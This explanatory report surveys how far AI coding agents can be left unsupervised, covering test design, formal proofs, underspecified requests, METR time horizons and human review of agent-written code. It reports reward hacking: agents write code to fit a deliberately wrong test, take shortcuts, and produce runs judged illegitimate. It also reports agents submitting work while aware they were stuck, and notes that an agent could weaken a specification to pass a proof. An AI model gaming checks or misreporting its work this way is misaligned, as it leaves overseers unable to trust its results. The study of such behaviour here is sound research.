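It can be hard to tell a cheat from a mistake, since both produce wrong code that passes the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this problem by making one of the tests wrong. Correct code fails that test, so an agent that passes must have written code to fit the wrong answer. The instructions forbid special treatment of test inputs and tell agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they can't finish the task as specified. The experiments covered 20,111 agents running on six models. Real projects contain faulty tests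 too, and an agent told to keep going until everything passes has the same choice, but without permission to stop and explain.

Asking agents not to misbehave helps a little. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate in *BAITBENCH* by about 6 percentage points, from above 50%. Audits that Gui cites found that agents searched less when their instructions named the forbidden sources. A specific ban may therefore work better than a general appeal, although these studies used different tasks. Removing the opportunity to misbehave is more dependable, for example by using hidden scenarios, as StrongDM does.

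Agents in Gui's study took shortcuts on hard tasks after their first attempts failed. A repair loop makes its extra attempts on those same tasks, so cheating is probably another reason to trust a pass less the later it comes.

### What a formal proof changes

Cadence's chip agent attempts formal proofs about digital logic, and agents can write such proofs for software too. Someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and the agent writes the program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, then verifies every step. If the proof holds, the program meets the specification, even for inputs nobody would have thought to try.

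A first specification for a program that sorts invoices by date might require that no invoice in the output has an earlier date than the one before it. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this, and an agent could prove it does. Requiring the output to contain the same invoices as the input, each the same number of times, rules that program out. The two requirements together fully describe sorting by date, but a program that meets them can still swap two invoices from the same day, which matters if the accounts department relies on the order in which the clerk entered them.

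In the repair loop, false passes are either programs that violate the specification or programs that satisfy it but aren't what anyone wanted. Suppose that 7 of the 10 false passes per hundred first attempts are violations. A proof requirement catches all 7, so *f* falls to 0.03 and *c* rises to 0.47. Three attempts then deliver a right program 84.5% of the time and a wrong one 5.1% of the time. These figures are somewhat generous because they assume that the agent can prove every program that is right. In practice, it will fail to prove some of them, the checker will reject those, and *r* will be lower.

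Repeated attempts are also less risky with a sound proof checker than with a test suite, where each attempt is another chance to produce code that passes for the wrong reason. With the checker, an agent can try ten thousand times and never prove something false. It could still pass by changing what it has to prove, for example by adding an assumption that the list of invoices is empty. So the agent must not be able to edit the specification, and anyone who relies on the proof has to read the specification and its assumptions, which take up a few lines for sorting.

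The proof can't establish whether those lines match what somebody meant. With the jet engine loads from GKN, for example, an agent could prove that its script applies the manufacturer's factor of 1.04 and passes every force on correctly, given that the input is in newtons. If the file is in pounds, the proof remains valid but the loads are wrong, because the error is in an assumption about the world outside the program.

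Even when the specification of a physical part is correct, some of the part's properties cannot be proved from the specification alone. A proof could show that the edges of the bolt holes in the shaft coupling are exactly 1.75 mm from the hub, because that follows from the dimensions. But whether the coupling survives a given torque depends on the steel, so a proof about its strength can only be as reliable as the measurements of the material.

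## Whether agents can work out what the designer meant

Tests and proofs check work against a written statement of what somebody wanted. Most requests leave out part of what the person wanted, so an agent has to fill the gaps before it can write the code or its tests.

People sometimes leave out details that seem too obvious to mention, or don't notice that two of their wishes conflict. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built problems like these into 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Real requests have similar gaps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, examined 112 software issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified. Of these, 65% lacked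 details of the failure itself, such as an error message, and 33% didn't make clear what the program should have done instead.

People may also not yet know what they want. Someone who asks for a desk lamp that is easy to adjust may not know how stiff the joint should be until they move one.

### Two programs for one sentence

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two different programs that both satisfy the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The other drops every number that appears more than once and returns [1, 3, 4].

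Suppose the numbers are tickets scanned at a concert door. An organiser who wants to count the tickets in use needs the first program, while one who wants to set aside any ticket that somebody may have copied needs the second. Both programs run and pass a test on a list without repeats. If the agent picks the wrong one, its own test will probably contain the same mistake, as with the like button.

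The agent can respond to the gap in three ways:

- It can infer the answer from context. If the program passes the list on to a function that admits people without further checks, the organiser probably wants the suspicious tickets gone.
- It can ask whether a repeated number should stay once or disappear, which takes the organiser a few seconds.
- It can guess silently. Keeping one copy is the usual reading, so the guess will often be right, but an organiser who meant the other thing gets no warning.

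A guess does less harm if the agent reports it, because the organiser can then correct it. Most benchmarks don't encourage agents to report guesses because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, they give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent checked.

### What happens when details are missing

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Coding agents then worked from the full text, from the short version alone, or from the short version with a simulated user who had the full text and answered questions. Agents in the third setting had to ask questions, because they hardly ever did so otherwise. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-text score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user could also tell the agents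 which files to change, information the full text didn't always include.

A second experiment tested whether agents notice a gap. Each agent received either the full or the short text and could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't ask about 44% of the short versions and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. When it was told that asking questions was critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any instructions. Under the strongest instructions, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every problem, including 93% of those with no gap.

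The better agents in that study inferred what they could before asking. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked about six straight away but obtained only slightly more information.

Newer models still differ widely in how readily they ask the user for missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks that lacked details, and each had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask, especially on complex tasks, but counts of its questions can't show how many missing details it overlooked.

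Trinh and colleagues found much larger losses than the 2025 study. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of their database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The benchmark is deliberately hard, because each task has three to five gaps and an agent must fill all of them. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 13% of attempts.

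OpenAI's models mostly didn't notice the gaps and acted on a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed them, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway. Noticing a gap is therefore not enough to make an agent ask. Training may help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other.

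Many gaps in a request appear only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the database request. An agent that bases all its questions on the request alone would therefore miss most of the gaps.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. The researchers, some of whom work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, based 100 tasks on software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. A language model played the client. The agent could inspect the project's files and ask questions, but it had to finish asking before it wrote any code. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when the model had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, with 67%.

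The 6% figure understates how well guessing usually works. Some tests depended on details an agent could hardly infer, such as the exact command that starts the program, and the instructions told agents to ask about them. Because of that instruction, the benchmark is a better measure of how well agents use a conversation than of whether they know they need one. The agents also misunderstood some of the client's answers. In a separate quiz, the models were wrong on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

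The quality of an agent's questions matters more than their number. In *Asking What Matters*, one model wrote questions about a shortened problem, a simulated user answered them, and a second model wrote the code. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average and raised the share of solved problems from 22.4% to 35.6%. A much smaller model, trained to ask questions, averaged 3.0 and reached 36.8%. Its training rewarded questions that a user could answer. For example, most people can copy an error message, but few can explain the order in which a program's internal components run. Without that part of the reward, the share of solved problems fell to 24.4%, two percentage points above the result with no questions.

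| Study | Coding model | Details missing, no questions | With questions | Full details | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 39.3% | 90.7% | At most 43% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% | At most 14% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
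| *Asking What Matters*, questions from GPT-5 | Seed OSS 36B | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |

The studies hid different information from the agents, so the rows don't rank the models. The two studies with the highest recovery had the agents ask questions before coding, whereas Trinh and colleagues left the agent to discover that it needed to ask.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

Agents are least likely to notice a missing restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do. It tested five models in four harnesses.

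| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody had told the agents about the limits in the last row, so the zero is little evidence of whether they obey limits. But an agent that doesn't know about a limit can finish the job without any sign of trouble, whereas one that lacks a goal tends to get stuck and so has a reason to ask. The agents got no replies to their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues used the runs with complete requests to estimate how much answers would have helped. They estimated that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% where the limits were missing.

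The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. With the same five models, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A team can therefore get its agents to ask more often by changing the harness instead of waiting for a better model. For limits that matter, blocking the forbidden action, as a sandbox does, is better than relying on the agent to ask.

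### Systems models, where no test reveals a wrong meaning

Before engineers build a car, they often describe it in a systems model, which records its parts, how they connect and what each must do. SysML v2 is a language for writing such models as text or diagrams. A compiler can check a model's grammar, but most models don't run, so there is no behaviour to test. A model that connects a fuel line to an electrical socket can compile without error, and engineers may not discover the mistake until they assemble the real parts.

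*Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, June 2026) describes a framework that looks for mistakes of this kind and leaves the decision to an engineer. The researchers wrote down which kinds of connection are physically compatible and which units fit which quantities. They then damaged copies of 256 valid model files. Some faults broke the grammar. Others broke only the physical rules, and the researchers kept these only if the damaged file still compiled. They trained two small language models on the damaged files, along with undamaged examples so that the language models would learn when to leave a file alone.

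The trained model receives a file and the relevant rules, and proposes a patch, a short list of lines to remove and add. In one example, a part's total mass has the type "force":

```
- attribute totalMass :> ISQ::force;
+ attribute totalMass :> ISQ::mass;
```

An engineer can check a patch at a glance and accept, edit or refuse it. After training, the share of physical faults repaired rose from 0.62% to 91.9% for one model and from 2.47% to 91.4% for the other. The models repaired fewer faults with patches than by rewriting the whole file. The difference was mostly in grammar faults, of which the smaller model repaired 62.9% with patches and 90.7% by rewriting the file.

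These numbers come from artificial faults, and 93% of the physical ones were bad connections between ports. A repair counted only if it matched the original file exactly, apart from comments and formatting. This put the untrained models at a disadvantage, because a different repair might also have been valid. The study didn't test the patches with engineers, who may find reviewing them harder than it looks. The smaller model left 98.1% of correct files alone. If an engineer ran it on 1,000 files, 20 of which contained a physical fault, it would repair about 18 of those and wrongly flag about 19 of the 980 good files, so roughly half of the proposed patches would be mistakes.

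The rules also describe what is physically possible, which includes designs the engineer doesn't want. If a vehicle has two fuel tanks and the model connects the pump to the wrong one, the connection breaks no rule because both ends are fuel ports.

*Stateful Multi-Agent LLMs for Cross-View Interface Alignment in Automotive Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Velsh, Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) describes a system from August 2026 that relies on consistency between diagrams instead. The system uses UML, an older modelling language related to SysML, to draw three diagrams in a fixed order: the components, the flow of decisions, and the messages that components exchange. It looks up the names of vehicle signals in an industry catalogue. A script checks the syntax, and a separate validator agent compares each diagram with the earlier ones. If the third diagram needs something that the first lacks,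 the system goes back, adds it and works forward again. After 40 rounds without agreement, a person has to step in.

The test case was a system that warns when somebody has left a child in a car. Traceability is the share of components in the message diagram that also exist in the component diagram. It was 18% for a language model alone, 34% with the signal catalogue, 41% with the syntax check as well, and 97% with the validator. The share of required signals that appeared under their exact names in the decision diagram rose from 12% to 87%. Both measures stayed below 100%, although the paper describes the result as "zero-error". The figures come from a single scenario.

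Higher consistency wouldn't help if the request were wrong. The design calls for the horn to sound if the cabin gets too hot while the car is locked. If an engineer typed "unlocked" by mistake, all three diagrams could agree and the horn would still stay silent when a child was trapped in a hot, locked car. Velsh and colleagues acknowledge that the validator catches structural mismatches but "cannot infer the true intent of a semantically flawed human prompt". It can also block a correct request, because the system won't design with a new sensor that isn't in the catalogue.

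More background information might help an agent spot such a slip. *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) proposes assembling policies, reference material and questions in a structured way, and scoring models for compliance with the intent. It also warns that language models tend to lose track of material in the middle of a long input, so an agent can miss even a written requirement.

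### Turning intent into something a person can confirm

Many people who can't write a full specification can still recognise a wrong answer. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, therefore wants agents to translate a request into statements that software can check and people can confirm. The simplest are examples that pair an input with its expected output. Conditions that every output must meet cover more cases, and a program can test them each time it runs. Logical statements suitable for proof cover every input. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate the program from them.

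TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from one request, looks for inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user about those. For the ticket list, it could show the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with the output [1, 2, 3, 4] and ask whether that is right. If the user says no, TiCoder can eliminate every program that gives this output, which keeps only one copy of the 2. In the best case, each answer halves the number of possible interpretations, so three answers can narrow eight interpretations to one.

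In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short, self-contained problems. The task was also easier than ordinary code review, because the developers only had to judge an example instead of working out what the code does.

TiCoder can ask only about differences among its own candidates. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, no example will distinguish them, so TiCoder never asks the organiser about it. Generating enough varied candidates also takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

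Conditions cover more than examples but are harder to get right. For a user who wants to remove repeated numbers from a list, Lahiri writes a condition in two lines of code. The first line requires every number in the result to appear exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include every number that appears exactly once in the original. Together they correctly reject [1, 2, 3, 4]. But they wrongly accept [1, 1, 3, 4], because 1 appears only once in the original list and neither line checks how often it appears in the result. A third line would fix this, but someone would have to notice the gap first.

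Expert reviewers also miss such holes in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Reviewers had rated it as strong, although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Software found the hole by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. This method requires some correct outputs, and only the user can confirm that they are correct.

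### Whether the intent exists beforehand

Nearly all of these experiments begin with a complete description and hide part of it. A simulated user has the answer before the agent starts and replies at once. That is a fair model of a bug report with a missing error message, but it can't represent the lamp joint, where nobody has the answer yet.

The case for full autonomy is strongest if people know what they want before the design exists and can express it in words, examples or rules. StrongDM's scenarios and the written rules of OpenAI's team both depend on this. If agents asked better questions, people would then only need to take part in a conversation at the start. The case for keeping people's final judgement is strongest if they form part of their intent while looking at what the agent has made, because they would then take back earlier answers however good the agent's questions were.

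*SWE-Clar* draws on real client conversations. Where clients added requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of those additions came in the first quarter of the conversation, so an agent that asked early could probably have obtained many of them. For the later additions, Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the client had forgotten to mention them or had thought of them after seeing some of the work. Where a client changed a requirement, they used the final version, so the figure doesn't show how often clients changed their minds. They also left out design jobs that were hard to judge objectively, which are probably the ones where people most often discover what they want along the way.

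A direct test would have clients approve a full set of requirements, give them software that meets every one, and record what they still want to change. TiCoder's questions can't replace this test, because an organiser who rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] may have known the answer all along or decided on seeing it. A small example is enough to get the answer about a list of numbers in either case, but for the lamp, somebody has to build a joint and let the person move it.

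## How far agents have worked alone in software

Coding agents can now finish some jobs that would take a skilled programmer two working days, but they still fail at some that would take an hour. How much of this work a team can leave to them depends on how often they fail at jobs of a given size and whether anyone would notice the failures.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't show how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

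To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do them as quickly as they can. It then runs each agent six times on every task, and software scores the results. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

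| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Best public models, February to March 2026 | About 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| AI companies' best internal models, February to March 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | About 16 hours | 4 hours |

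The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The February and March figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from a report METR published in May. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the 50% figure comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and the 80% figure from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Marcus and Naam both think people read too much into METR's chart.

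The 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026), but the estimates for long tasks are rough. In January 2026, METR's set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR revised its tasks and the software that runs them, although the model hadn't changed.

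By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Naam cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which the best available models complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

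### What a 50% horizon leaves out

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that nobody has figures for 95% or 99% success. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The two horizons METR does publish give some idea of how quickly task length falls as the required reliability rises. For the best public models of early 2026, an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 1.5 hours, is

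chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/12)^(2/3))

where *t* is the length of the task in hours. On this curve, success reaches 90% for tasks of 27 minutes, 95% for tasks of about 9 minutes, and 99% for tasks of 44 seconds. The last figure lies so far from the 50% and 80% points that the choice of curve determines most of it, so it isn't a forecast. But a model with a 12-hour horizon could easily fail one ten-minute job in twenty.

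An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a team could identify the jobs its agent always gets right, which it would have to do from its own records, it could delegate those with much more confidence than the horizon suggests.

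For unsupervised work, the most serious omission in a time horizon is that it counts all failures alike. If an agent gives up or its program crashes, the team loses some time, but if it delivers faulty work that appears to pass, the mistake goes into the product. One model could therefore be much riskier to leave unsupervised than another with the same horizon. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, though a team relying only on the automatic score would have accepted them.

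METR's tasks are also more forgiving than many real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: software can score every task, agents don't have to work with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often recover and still score a success. Long time horizons on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely work alone on a live system.

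### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

Agents do less well on real jobs. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks from its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The curve above predicts success on 68% to 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks, about three times OpenAI's figure for March. Much of the difference may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR's professionals are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who is ten times faster, its two-to-four-hour tasks would take METR's professionals 20 to 40 hours, and the curve predicts success on only 31% to 42% of tasks that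 long. The remaining gap could come from vague requests, faulty tools and untidy work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. That adjustment is reasonable for judging how capable the models are. The lower, unadjusted figure is a better guide for a team deciding what to leave unattended, because the team's requests will sometimes be ambiguous and its tools will sometimes break.

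OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% may overstate how much the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In a hypothetical case where agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the jobs to three fifths would raise the average success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The figures could also understate the improvement, since researchers may give better agents harder work.

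Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI gives three of the rates below, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
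| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Agents do best at reading and reporting, and worst at building or changing things. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives similar results for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. This pattern suits people who want to give agents more autonomy where the risk is lower, because a wrong report is usually easier to correct than a wrong change to a running system.

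Monitoring is a partial exception. If an agent overlooks a failing training run, there may be no sign of the mistake, and the company keeps paying for computing until somebody checks. A team could let an agent do the routine watching and set ordinary automatic alarms for the few most important measurements. Agents succeed much less often with code that serves models, but tests and speed measurements can expose many of the failures. Success rates alone therefore aren't enough to decide which stages to delegate, because a hidden failure does more harm in some stages than in others.

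Even a low success rate can make an agent worth trying if someone checks the result. Suppose a job would take an engineer three hours, and checking the agent's version takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the engineer does the whole job by hand. The expected time is

time to check + chance of failure × time to do the job

At the 25% success rate for serving code, that comes to 2 hours 45 minutes, slightly less than the three hours the job takes by hand. At 79%, it comes to about 1 hour 8 minutes. Having the agent try first saves time whenever its success rate is above 17%, the half-hour check divided by the three-hour job. But if nobody checked, three out of four pieces of serving code would be wrong or unfinished. A team can therefore let an agent try a stage first long before the agent is reliable enough to handle it alone.

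The half-hour is probably optimistic for difficult work. TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Researchers at OpenAI still use agents heavily, and many evidently value them even though the agents often need their help. The median researcher's use in October came to $2,400 a day at the company's list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

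Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job at OpenAI. Researchers who do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

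METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. People therefore still have good reason to choose the direction of research themselves, though that may change. One OpenAI researcher claimed to have better judgement about ideas than the models, but had no confidence that this advantage would last long.

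### A compiler and a browser built by agents

Early in 2026, Anthropic and Cursor each had agents build a large program with very little human involvement. Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) describes what people supplied and what the agents made.

At Anthropic, researcher Nicholas Carlini gave sixteen Claude agents an empty repository and asked them to write a compiler for the C programming language that could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. Carlini mainly set up the environment and the test harness the agents used to check their progress. The agents opened tasks, wrote the code in Rust, ran the tests and fixed their mistakes. After a couple of weeks and a few thousand test runs, the compiler could handle Linux and other well-known open-source projects.

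Carlini says the compiler isn't ready to replace GCC, the standard open-source one. It is slower, uses existing tools for a few difficult steps, and contains code that an experienced compiler engineer wouldn't release.

Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a browser engine, the part of a web browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. They started from an empty repository and worked for a week. The result, FastRender, has over a million lines of Rust in about a thousand files and can load real websites. Cursor calls it an experiment and doesn't present it as a browser for people to use.

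Lopopolo's team at OpenAI took five months to produce about as much code. At 400 lines an hour, reading FastRender would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

Both projects suited agents unusually well. C and the web have detailed public standards, so nobody had to invent the requirements, and existing C programs and websites gave the agents plenty to test against. The builds are good evidence that agents can organise a lot of work among themselves when the goal is clear from the start, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a new product whose users are still deciding what they want.

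### Whether anyone can change the code afterwards

A program that works may still be hard to change later. Software Improvement Group scored the compiler and FastRender from 1 to 5 on how easy they would be to change and how clearly their parts fit together, and compared the scores with those of more than 30,000 other systems. It also scored OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Developers build OpenClaw with AI tools too, but they decide its structure and which changes to merge.

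| Program | People's part | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | Set the goal and started the agents | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Set the goal and built the test harness | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw | Chose the structure and decided what to merge | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The company wants new systems to start at 4 and considers anything below 2 comparable to old software that is slow and risky to change. In the two agent-built programs, it found the same logic in several places, inconsistent names and parts that depended heavily on one another. When logic is duplicated, an agent may fix a bug in one copy and miss the others.

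Software Improvement Group sells Sigrid, the tool that produced these scores, and recommends it in the article to companies that use coding agents. The company compared only three systems, and they differ in much more than human involvement. FastRender and the compiler were short experiments to see what agents could achieve, while OpenClaw is a product with users and a community of contributors. The company read the code without running full tests, so the scores don't show how well any of the programs work. It also gives no costs for the two experiments.

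The company attributes OpenClaw's lead to human involvement, such as an architect who set the boundaries between its parts before and during the work. That explanation is plausible, but choosing the structure is a different job from reviewing each change. Lopopolo's team also set its product's structure but had linters enforce it, so a score for that product would help show which kind of involvement matters. If setting the structure turned out to be enough, people could design the program and leave individual changes to agents.

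OpenClaw also had a serious security flaw despite its human maintainers. A malicious website could guess the password of an assistant running on the visitor's computer and take control of it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in about a day, which is a good argument for having someone responsible for the code, but they hadn't kept it out when deciding what to merge. OpenClaw's maintainability score is also well below 4.

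These scores describe each program at one moment and estimate how hard it will be to change. A more direct test would have agents add fifty features to each program in sequence, and would record how many additions broke something older and whether each one took more work than the last. The programs could turn out to be easier or harder to change than the scores suggest. Agents can search a million lines much faster than people, so untidy code may slow them down less. But they also tend to copy the patterns they find, as Lopopolo's team discovered, so the code may get worse with each addition.

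### What public repositories record

Most open-source projects use agents on a far smaller scale. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology. They examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, all in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer read the agent's code, made any corrections and handled the merge. Including cases where one person reviewed the code and left it unchanged brings the share close to nine in ten.

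The median repository received only one or two agent pull requests in the three months. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users raised that average. Only 25 projects produced agent pull requests as fast as a working developer produces code, so the study provides little evidence about teams that run agents all day. In small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, most of those requests still went through one reviewer.

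Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. A second person may still help despite the similar rates, because single developers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes, and the researchers didn't track whether merged code later caused problems.

More recently, Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in preview, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests. The sample covers 16 July to 14 August 2026 and repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars. Even if the sample is representative, it is small enough that the true share could be about six percentage points higher or lower. The index also publishes rates for individual agents.

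| Agent | Human reviewer, organisations' or starred repositories | Human reviewer, all sampled repositories | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 79.5% | 66.7% | 25 minutes |
| Cursor | 70.7% | 40% | 47 minutes |
| Claude Code | 44.4% | 31.7% | 20 minutes |
| Devin | 32% | 13.3% | 22 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 32% | 20% | 20 minutes |

Someone may have read the code even when a merge has no recorded review. GitHub records a review only when somebody submits one, so a developer can read all the changes and merge them without submitting a review. Someone using Claude Code or Codex on their own computer may also have watched the agent, corrected it and tried the program before the pull request existed. And because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, a solo developer whose agent works through their account can't approve the result even after reading every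 line.

These habits probably explain some of the differences between agents. Copilot's cloud agent works on GitHub itself, so any reading is more likely to leave a record there. Claude Code often runs in a developer's terminal, where GitHub can't record who read what.

A recorded review is also poor evidence of careful reading, since an approval after a quick glance leaves the same record. The merge times don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes either, since twenty minutes is long enough for a small change but far too short for a large one.

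The two sets of figures don't show that human review declined between 2025 and 2026. Raida and Hou looked at who committed code as well as who reviewed it, while Amplifying looked only for a reviewer. If a developer corrected an agent's code and merged it without submitting a review, Raida and Hou could count that person as the single developer, while Amplifying could count no reviewer. Some merges in Amplifying's sample probably did go through unread, since some teams now forbid human review. Public records don't show which ones, because they don't show whether a developer read the code in an editor before the pull request existed.

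## How far agents have worked alone in chip, radio and mechanical design

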